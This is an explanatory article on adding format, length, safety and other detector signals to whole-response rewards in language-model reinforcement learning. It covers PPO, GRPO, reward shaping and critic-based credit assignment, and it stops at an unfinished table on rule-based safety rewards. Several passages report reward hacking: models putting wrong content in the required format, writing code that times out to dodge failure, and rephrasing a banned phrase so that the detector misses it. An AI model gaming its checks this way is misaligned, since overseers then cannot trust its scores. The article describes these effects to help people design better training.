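# Adding format checks, safety flags and other cheap signals to whole-response rewards in reinforcement learning

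## Whole-response rewards and the signals added to them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions. They usually give each answer one score. That score often combines a main rating of the answer's quality with smaller bonuses or penalties from automatic checks that need little computation, such as a check on the answer's layout or a filter for unsafe content. The learning algorithm receives the number each check contributes, but not the words that produced it.

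### From tokens to a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns these probabilities. A round of reinforcement learning begins with the policy generating one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.

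The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main sources for a response's score. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. An answer checker is an ordinary program. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program picks the final number out of the response, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. Some designers give a reward of 1 only when every test passes, while others give a reward in proportion to the number of tests passed.

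Both sources yield a response-level reward, a single number that scores the whole response. In classical reinforcement learning, a game or robot simulator can give a reward after every move. Here, as Lambert explains, training treats the complete response as a single action. A solution that goes wrong only in its last line therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a nonsensical response.

A policy trained only to maximise reward can drift into producing poor text that scores well. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of training. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have since dropped it. Lambert says they did so because their rewards proved less prone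 to over-optimisation and because a model without the penalty can explore further in a long training run.

### How one number reaches every token

An update changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so training has to convert the reward into a weight for each token. This weight is the advantage, the amount by which a response or token did better or worse than expected. For each sampled token, the update moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the token's log-probability, scaled by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the expected reward removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction.

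The algorithm uses the reward as a number and never differentiates it, so any program that outputs a number can supply the reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, maximises the following quantity for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2, so a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction gets no further push from the same batch. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1 and the formula reduces to the plain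 rule above.

PPO usually trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response, so different tokens can have different advantages. If the critic's prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when a certain token appears, the simplest form of the calculation gives that token an advantage of −0.5. But the critic learns from whole-response scores, which don't identify the passage that lowered the reward, so it has to learn this from patterns across many examples.

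Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does away with the critic. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the responses serve as one another's yardstick:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G},\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t\le T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta}$$

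$J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, $R_i$ is its reward, $T_i$ is its length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. $D_{i,t}$ is the KL term for one token, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Group normalisation converts $R_i$ to $A_i$, which is the same for every token in the response.

If the policy writes four responses to the question about the primes and two of them reach 77, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

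| Response | Length in tokens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of the first token | Advantage of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 77 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 300 | 77 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 200 | 58 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that C lists all eight primes correctly and slips only in the addition. Each of its 80 tokens still gets −1, the correct primes included, and each of B's 300 tokens gets +1, including any detour that contributed nothing. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a technical survey, state the rule outright: GRPO computes the advantage from the response's total reward and applies it uniformly to every token, whereas PPO's varies with position. (The factor $1/T_i$ does spread B's push over more tokens than A's. Within one response it makes no distinction.)

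The exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Wang and colleagues divide by $G$; dividing by $G-1$, the other common choice, would make the four advantages roughly ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different way of limiting the size of updates, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore select training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

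### The cheap signals

A reward model is expensive to build. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts with human comparisons of responses to train the one behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Designers can check many properties they care about without building a reward model, by using detectors. A detector is any automatic check for whether a response has some property, and it fires when it reports that the property is present. It may be a one-line rule, a classifier, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, or another language model used as a judge.

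| Signal | What the detector inspects | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the text matches a required pattern, for instance reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another | One pattern match, close to nothing |
| Length | The number of tokens, against a target or a limit | A count, close to nothing |
| Language | Whether the response stays in the language of the prompt | A word count or a small classifier |
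| Code that runs | Whether the code compiles, or how many tests it passes | Execution in an isolated environment, up to several seconds |
| Safety classifier | Whether the content belongs to a prohibited category | One pass through a trained model |
| Cheating monitor | The reasoning and actions, for signs that the model gamed the task | A call to a language model that reads the whole record |

These signals are common in published training recipes. Lambert finds format rewards in DeepSeek R1, Magistral, OpenReasonerZero and Skywork OR-1, language rewards in DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, and length penalties in Kimi 1.5 and INTELLECT-2. Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, combines several signals. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers check for the tags around the reasoning, verify mathematics with the algebra package SymPy, pass code to a C++ compiler, and run a classifier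 to confirm that the model reasons in the user's language.

Format checks and similar signals can take very little code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the format check is a single regular expression that yields 1.0 for a match and 0.0 otherwise. The code check runs each test with a five-second limit and returns the fraction that passed. A safety detector can be almost as simple. The book's running example is an assistant for people with diabetes, whose safety score starts at 1.0 and loses points for each violation, such as recommending insulin when blood glucose is below 80 mg/dL. The detector's five rules catch the dangers Roitman anticipated, but Roitman concedes that they may miss new ones, which means that recall, the share of real violations the detector catches, may be low outside the known cases.

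Simple checks are often easy to satisfy without doing the task properly. Roitman warns that models learn to put wrong content in the right format, and that they may write code that times out to avoid an outright failure. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

### Adding the signals to the main reward

The usual way to combine everything is a weighted sum:

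$$R = R_{\text{main}} + \sum_k w_k s_k$$

$R_{\text{main}}$ comes from the reward model or answer checker. The signal $s_k$ is the output of detector $k$, which is either 1 if it fires and 0 if not, or a graded score. The designer picks the weight $w_k$, which is positive for wanted properties and negative for unwanted ones. Adding terms to a reward to guide learning is generally called reward shaping.

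In one of Roitman's examples correctness has weight 1.0, format 0.3 and length 0.1. Applying the 0.3 to the four responses about primes, and supposing that only A and C follow the required format, gives this:

| Response | Correct | Format | R | Advantage without the format signal | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | +1 | +1.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 | +0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.67 |
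| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.25 |

Training now favours A over B and pushes D down harder than C. To get this result the designer edits the scoring function and leaves the rest alone, as a sketch of the program makes plain:

```
def reward(response):
    r = is_correct(response)
    r = r + 0.3 * has_format(response)    # the added signal
    return r

R = [reward(y) for y in responses]
A = (R - mean(R)) / (std(R) + 0.0001)
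update(policy, responses, A)
```

Deleting the marked line removes the signal, and adding a similar line would add a language check. The last two lines, which are the learning algorithm, stay the same either way. Software libraries make use of this separation. The GRPO trainer in Roitman's example, from the open-source library TRL, accepts a list of scoring functions and a list of weights, so adding a signal means adding one entry to each list.

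Choosing the weights is harder than it looks. Roitman calls the weighted sum simple but sensitive to scale. A bonus of 0.3 is substantial next to an answer checker that gives 0 or 1, but has little effect next to a reward model whose outputs range over ten points. Different combinations of verdicts can also add up to the same total and so lead to the same update.

With group normalisation, a small bonus has a small effect only in groups where the main reward also varies. Suppose all four responses are wrong, and A and C again have the right format. The rewards are 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.15, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The format signal alone now produces an update as strong as the one correctness produced before. Cutting its weight to 0.03 would change almost nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Lambert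 describes how this division enlarges the advantages of groups whose rewards barely differ, and notes a proposal to drop it. Without the division, the advantages in this example would be ±0.15 at the original weight and ±0.015 at the reduced one.

### The learner as a black box

A designer who adds a detector's verdict to $R$ treats the learning algorithm as a black box, dealing only with its inputs and outputs. The designer changes only the score and assumes that training will adjust the right tokens. The verdict is a position-free signal, meaning that it doesn't indicate which tokens caused it. This leaves the algorithm with all of the credit assignment, the problem of deciding which tokens a reward should make more or less likely. The designer's assumption is often reasonable, because over many sampled responses the tokens that affect a verdict occur with it more consistently than other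 tokens do.

This arrangement is convenient because one team can write detectors while another maintains the training code, and either can replace its part without consulting the other. But it often discards the location of what the detector found. Roitman's correctness check searches the response for the answer tags, extracts the text between them and compares it with the right answer. The program has located the answer exactly, but it returns only 1.0 or 0.0. A search for a forbidden phrase also finds the phrase's position, and a judge model can quote the offending sentence if the designer asks for that. Other detectors, such as a length check, have no location to return because they measure the whole response.

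Standard practice already applies one signal, the KL penalty, to each token separately. In PPO training on human preferences, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token before they compute advantages, which Lambert points out gives token-level credit assignment. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward and includes a separate KL term for each token in the objective. In both algorithms, a token whose probability has drifted far from the starting model is penalized at its own position, while a format bonus or a safety flag enters through the total $R$.

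## A worked example: one forbidden phrase in a 500-token response

An assistant answers questions about savings, and its developer doesn't want it to write "guaranteed returns". The detector is a text search that outputs $F=1$ if the phrase occurs anywhere in a response and $F=0$ if it doesn't. The reward is $R=-F$, which leaves out the main reward to make the penalty's effect easier to follow. Every response is 500 tokens long. At token 250, the policy completes the phrase 10 percent of the time and otherwise writes something harmless. The learner receives −1 or 0 for the whole response and no information about where the phrase occurred.

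### From the penalty to an update

Let $y$ be a response, $y_t$ its token number $t$, and $h_t$ everything before that token, including the prompt. The policy with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, so the expected reward is $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. Training moves $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

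$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{500}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

The last step holds because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The expression in brackets is the plain update rule with the reward in place of the advantage.

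To find what one token contributes, hold the text before it fixed and average over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h_t)=\nabla\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid h_t)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the pushes cancel whenever every possible next token has the same multiplier.

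If a response already contains the phrase before token 300, nothing the policy writes at that token can change the verdict. The multiplier is therefore −1 for every choice, and the average contribution is zero. A single sample makes the sampled word less likely, but samples with a different word at that point make it more likely.

For a token before the violation, let $q(h_t,v)$ be the probability that the finished response will contain the phrase if $v$ comes next. The average contribution is

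$$-\sum_v q(h_t,v)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(v\mid h_t).$$

If $q$ is the same for every $v$, this is zero too. If some words make the phrase more likely later on, the update lowers their probability. At token 250, $q$ is 1 for the word that completes the phrase and 0 for every other word.

The software samples each token at random with known probabilities, so each token acts as a small randomised trial of its own effect on the verdict. The updates are therefore correct on average, even if the learner isn't told where the forbidden phrase is.

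The same cancellation allows training to subtract a baseline from the reward. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this is valid if the baseline uses only the text so far and information that is independent of the current token given that text. This condition excludes later tokens and the response's own reward. Here the natural baseline is the expected reward, −0.1, which gives violating responses an advantage of −0.9 and clean ones +0.1.

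Unlike this derivation, GRPO includes the response's own reward in the group mean, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that this only shrinks all advantages by the same factor. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would turn −0.9 and +0.1 into −3 and +0.33 under the formula that *SPPO* (2026) derives for two-valued rewards. In groups of eight, 43 percent would contain no violation and so produce no update.

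Dividing by response length matters more when lengths vary. A penalty spread over a longer response is smaller per token. On average, the update therefore favours continuing after a violation, and later tokens no longer contribute zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a possible cause of the growth in response length developers see during training, and also finds it in popular open-source PPO implementations.

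### How much noise the missing position adds

A gradient estimate that is right on average is little help if it takes too many samples to average out the noise. We can calculate how many it takes in a toy model. Each token is an independent choice between two options, $x_t=1$ or $x_t=0$, with its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of choosing 1. The gradient of the log-probability is then $x_t-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of choosing 1. The violation is $x_{250}=1$, which has probability $p_{250}=0.1$, and $p_t=0.5$ for every other token. The advantage is $A=-(x_{250}-0.1)$.

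The signal is the average update. It is zero for 499 of the parameters, and for token 250 it is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(x_{250}-0.1)^2\big]=-0.1\times0.9=-0.09,$$

with a squared length of 0.0081.

The noise is the total variance of the update. Each irrelevant token adds $\mathbb{E}[A^2]\times\mathbb{E}[(x_t-0.5)^2]=0.09\times0.25=0.0225$. The deciding token adds $0.0657-0.0081=0.0576$. Averaging over $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$, so noise equals signal when $N$ is the total variance divided by 0.0081.

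| Tokens that receive the update | Total variance | Samples until noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 11.285 | 1,393 |
| Tokens 1 to 250 | 5.660 | 699 |
| Token 250 only | 0.058 | 7 |

Leaving out the tokens after the violation only halves the noise, because the violation sits in the middle. Knowing the deciding token reduces it almost 200-fold. (Without the baseline, the figures in the first and last rows would be 1,549 and 9.)

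One clean estimate of the direction takes 1,393 samples, but training can start updating with fewer. With small steps, the noise averages out over successive batches while the signal accumulates. The number depends heavily on the assumptions. In real text, the context nearly determines many of the tokens. If the other 499 choices were 99 to 1 instead of 50/50, the first row would fall to 62.

If the policy violated the rule only 1 percent of the time, the first row would rise to about 12,700, so the signal weakens as training succeeds. Longer responses have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts DeepSeek-R1's average response at about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. At that length, with the rest of the toy model unchanged, the signal would equal the noise only after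 about 64,000 samples.

### What changes when the tokens share weights

In the toy model, the parameter that controls the phrase receives the same update in all three rows of the table, and taken alone it needs seven samples in each. Leaving out the phrase's position does harm because the update also perturbs 499 parameters that have nothing to do with the phrase.

A language model computes all 500 choices from the same weights rather than from separate parameters, so noise from irrelevant tokens also enters the updates to the weights that determine the phrase's probability. In the extreme case, a single shared parameter shifts the log-odds of all 500 choices together. Its average update is still −0.09 and its variance is still 11.285, so the ratio is again 1,393, but now no parameter receives the phrase's signal without noise from the other tokens.

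Shared weights also make the method usable. A given stretch of 250 tokens will almost never recur word for word, so a model with separate parameters for each one would learn nothing from one response that it could apply to the next. With shared weights, penalizing the phrase in one response lowers its probability in others. Although the other tokens contribute zero to the update on average, an update caused entirely by "guaranteed returns" may also make the model less likely to write that the government guarantees a deposit.

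### Where the detector fires and what caused the violation

In the toy model, the violation is caused entirely at the place where the detector fires. Suppose instead that the assistant opens 10 percent of its answers with a sales pitch and the rest with a plain comparison of accounts. It writes "guaranteed returns" after 95 percent of the pitches and never after a comparison. The overall violation rate is 9.5 percent, close to the earlier figure, but the average updates are very different.

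| Choice | Whole-response penalty | Penalty on the flagged words only |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a pitch | −0.0855 | 0 |
| Completing the phrase after a pitch | −0.00475 | −0.00475 |

The opening receives 18 times as much of the update as the phrase, because the policy is nearly certain to write the phrase by the time it gets there, and nearly certain choices have small gradients. If the penalty applies only to the flagged words, the opening isn't penalized, even though it led to the phrase. Training then does nothing directly to discourage the pitch, and slowly teaches the policy to finish it in other words, such as "assured gains", that the text search doesn't match.

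The developer can use the firing position without this loss by attaching the penalty to the token where the phrase ends and scaling each token's update only by the reward that arrives at that token or later. The penalty then affects the tokens up to the end of the phrase, including the opening, but none after it. This is the middle row of the noise table. It introduces no bias as long as later text can't change the verdict. That holds for a text search, but perhaps not for a judge model that doesn't penalize a claim if the response later corrects it.

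Zhang defines credit as a causal contrast, the difference in expected reward between two actions taken at the same point, with the policy continuing in the same way after each. The contrast between opening with the pitch and opening with the comparison is 0.95 penalty points. The definition requires a stated alternative because comparing the pitch with a third opening could give a different number.

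Finished transcripts alone may not show whether an action raised or lowered the reward. In one of Zhang's examples, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the recorded reward is always 1. This record is equally consistent with the first action being half a point better or half a point worse on average. Training on freshly sampled text avoids this problem because the software randomises each token given the visible text. A judge model that reads a finished transcript and quotes the offending step lacks this protection, and Zhang treats judges' verdicts as proxies until someone checks them against interventions.

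Assigning credit more finely can also hurt training when the score is unreliable. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that splitting a noisy preference score into token-level rewards amplifies its errors. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then allows only a bounded adjustment within each sentence, which they report makes training more stable. This concern matters little for an exact text search and more for a judge's impression of tone, which may not belong to any particular word.

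### One violation or five

A yes/no flag gives the same −1 to a response with one forbidden phrase as to a response with five. As derived above, the flag's value can't change after the first violation, so the average update does nothing to discourage a second.

Suppose a response has five places where the phrase could occur, each independently with probability $q$. Under a flag, the average push against the phrase at one place is $q(1-q)(1-q)^4$, because that place affects the flag only if the phrase is absent from the other four. Under a penalty of 1 for each occurrence, it is $q(1-q)$.

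| Chance of the phrase at each place | Push under a yes/no flag | Push under a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.000009 | 0.09 |

The flag hardly works for a policy that breaks the rule constantly, though it is tolerable for one that seldom does. With $q=0.9$, 99,999 responses in 100,000 contain at least one violation, so in nearly every GRPO group all the responses would be flagged and the group would produce no update. Counting the violations in each response fixes this, even without recording where they occur.

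### When a bonus changes which response is best

So far the penalty has been the whole reward. Adding it to a main reward may change which response is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. They considered a general decision process with states $s$, a reward for each move from one state to the next, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1.

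**Theorem.** Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, called a potential. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ does not change which policies are optimal.

**Proof for a response of $T$ tokens.** Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_T$ the finished response, and set $\Phi(s_T)=0$. The added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

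because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every response to the prompt gains the same amount, whatever its content or length. The expected reward of every policy on that prompt therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. ∎

The original theorem also covers processes that never end. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the general proof and notes that the shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added transition reward may make a worse policy the best one. For language-model agents, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two conditions that are easy to overlook: the potential must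 be zero at the end, and the added terms must use the same discount as the main reward.

A format bonus violates the first of these. Suppose that, of two responses to the same prompt, one scores 0.9 for quality but lacks the required tags, and the other scores 0.7 and has them. A plain bonus adds 0.3 for the tags. A telescoping bonus, whose terms cancel as in the proof, uses a potential of 0.3 from when the tags open until the response ends, so it adds 0.3 when the tags open and subtracts 0.3 at the last token.

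| Response | Quality | Total with the plain bonus | Total with the telescoping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, no tags | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weaker answer, with tags | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The plain bonus reverses the order. The designer often wants this, because a program may be unable to read an answer without tags. But it makes format part of the goal, and the weight of 0.3 sets how much quality the policy may give up for it. The telescoping bonus doesn't change the goal, so it can't make a model use tags that the main reward doesn't already favour.

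Bonuses that a policy can collect repeatedly are riskier. Klassen recalls an early experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. If the reward had been based on a potential, riding away would have lost as much as riding back earned. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws the same distinction for rewards that language models write: a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate but may still change which course of action is best, while a bonus at every step can favour longer courses of action. A language check that gave 0.01 points for each token in the user's language would give 5 points to a 500-token answer and 10 to one twice as long.

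If a telescoping bonus leaves the goal unchanged, it can only help by changing how the policy learns. When training scales each token's update by the reward still to come, the bonus changes that reward from $R$ to $R-\Phi(s_t)$ in the undiscounted case, so the potential acts as a baseline that varies with position. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result for algorithms that learn an estimated value for each action. A learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that starts from different estimates. The guarantee that the goal stays unchanged assumes a fixed potential. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a model of response length as the potential, notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

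Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the expected reward from each state, and that using it would make learning easy. PPO's critic estimates the expected reward under the current policy.

### How a critic can recover the position

Let $V(h_t)$ be the critic's prediction from the text before token $t$. The simplest training method minimises the squared difference between $V(h_t)$ and $R$ over all prefixes of each sampled response. In the first version of the phrase example, all 500 prefixes of a violating response have the same target, −1. Across many responses, however, the best-fitting predictions are about −0.1 before token 250. After it, they are −1 if the phrase appeared and 0 if it didn't. The prediction therefore drops at the violation, even though the targets don't include its position.

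PPO turns these predictions into advantages by a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),$$

where the actual reward $R$ replaces the prediction once the response is complete. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far training relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is just the change in prediction that a token causes. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-V(h_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, describe GRPO as the $\lambda=1$ case with one baseline for the whole response, and put the usual PPO setting for training on human preferences at about 0.95.

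With a perfect critic, the toy model gives these figures:

| $\lambda$ | Tokens that receive an update | Samples until noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens 1 to 250, equally | 699 |
| 0.95 | Tokens 1 to 250, fading by 5 percent per token going back from 250 | 33 |
| 0 | Token 250 only | 7 |

A perfect critic would thus recover everything the detector failed to pass on. It would also handle the sales pitch correctly, because its prediction would fall from −0.095 to −0.95 as soon as the pitch appeared, well before the detector could find anything.

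Real critics make errors, and the effect of those errors depends on $\lambda$. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that at $\lambda=1$ a bad critic makes the update noisier but still correct on average, while at lower values its errors bias the update. If the critic's estimate doesn't fall at an early cause of the phrase, but only 100 tokens later when the phrase appears, $\lambda=0.95$ passes just $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent, of the penalty back to that cause.

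### When critics fail

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how well a critic assigns credit to individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each of its own partial solutions 256 times and used the success rate as the true value. Most reasoning steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in reward. A critic can evidently predict which responses will succeed without identifying which step made the difference.

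Their alternative dropped the critic and estimated each step's value from nine fresh continuations. Each round of training took up to five times as long, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces two further failures on long responses to how the critic is trained. The first comes from the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is trained to score finished responses and gives unfinished ones low scores. The copy therefore predicted too little reward early in a response, which inflated the advantages of early tokens and taught the policy to write less. The second comes from computing the critic's training targets with $\lambda=0.95$, which shrank the final reward to almost nothing by the time it reached the early tokens. Training the critic in advance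 and setting $\lambda=1$ for its targets raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that an ordinary critic has too little information, because it must infer both what earns reward and what the policy will write next from a prefix alone. They gave their critic other responses to the same prompt and those responses' rewards, then compared its squared errors with an ordinary critic's.

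| Critic | Early third | Middle third | Last third | AIME 2025 at $\lambda=0.99$ | AIME 2025 at $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| Sees other responses | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 16.56% | 29.27% |

The extra information made no real difference at $\lambda=0.99$, where the critic is little more than a baseline, but at $\lambda=0$ training worked only with it. The experiment used a small model, mathematics problems and a fixed critic, and the error figures come from only 16 responses. Those figures also conflict with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that their critic got worse towards the end of a solution, so there is no settled rule about where in a response a critic is least reliable.

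Larger experiments have since made critics look more practical. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained critics for models of up to 397 billion parameters. They found that early training data contained too few long, correct responses, and that the critic's newly added output layer dominated its first updates. They collected responses from policies of different strengths and loosened the limit on the size of the critic's updates. At the largest size, their method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, against 85.1 for a modern variant of GRPO. On one of the two smallest models, the gain was only 0.6 points. Their formula sets $\lambda$ to $1-1/(1.5T)$, or 0.9987 for a 500-token response. With this value and a perfect critic, the toy model would need about 510 samples, so even this method makes only limited use of the phrase's position.

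Wen and colleagues let the critic replace the final reward, but only on problems where recent checks had found its predictions accurate. They also had it judge stretches of up to 10,000 tokens instead of single tokens. On olympiad-level proofs, their 4-billion-parameter model passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. Progress levelled off earlier when they shortened the stretches to 2,000 tokens. So even a critic good enough to replace the reward was more useful when it judged passages many times longer than the whole 500-token response about savings.

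All these studies used reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics, where a half-finished solution is hard to judge. A forbidden phrase is far easier for a critic to judge because the violation appears in the text. If violations are rare, however, the critic has few examples to learn from, which makes the task somewhat harder again.

The developer can't just give the critic the detector's verdict. Manvi and colleagues tried the equivalent by giving a critic the complete response and its reward. The critic learned to repeat the reward at every position, which makes every advantage zero. Like the complete response and its reward, the firing position depends on tokens the policy has yet to write, so it fails Venkatraman and colleagues' condition. The developer has to use the firing position outside the critic, by placing the penalty at that token or by choosing which tokens the penalty may affect.

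## OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards

A text search can enforce a ban on one phrase, but many safety rules concern qualities it can't detect, such as whether a refusal sounds judgmental. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, in which a language model checks each response for up to 18 such qualities and a weighted sum of the results goes into the reward. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied scores instead of adding them, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes. Other developers have made weighted checklists a standard way to train on open-ended tasks.

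### Sparrow's rule model

Two years earlier, DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 written rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how human raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these dialogues and used most to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule anywhere in a dialogue.

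The reward for a statement of $T$ tokens was

$$R=\tilde R_{\text{pref}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde R_{\text{rule},i}-(aT+bI).$$

$\tilde R_{\text{pref}}$ is the score from a model of human preferences, and $\tilde R_{\text{rule},i}$ is the score for following rule $i$. The tildes mark scores rescaled by their running mean and standard deviation during training, because the two models' outputs have different ranges. The small constant $a$ penalizes length, and the large constant $b$ penalizes malformed statements ($I=1$). The whole reward is given at the end of the statement.

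Training Sparrow on preferences alone made it more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of adversarial conversations. Every rule had the same weight, so making a threat counted the same as being repetitive.

Mu and colleagues kept the separate rules but replaced the trained rule model with an existing language model that follows written instructions. They also fitted the weights so that the combined reward would rank responses in the intended order.

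### From written policies to yes/no propositions

Human safety ratings are slow to collect and go out of date when the rules change. Instructions to raters also leave gaps. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users outside the US.

The method starts from two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy, neither of which is a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types.

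| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal response | Features in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
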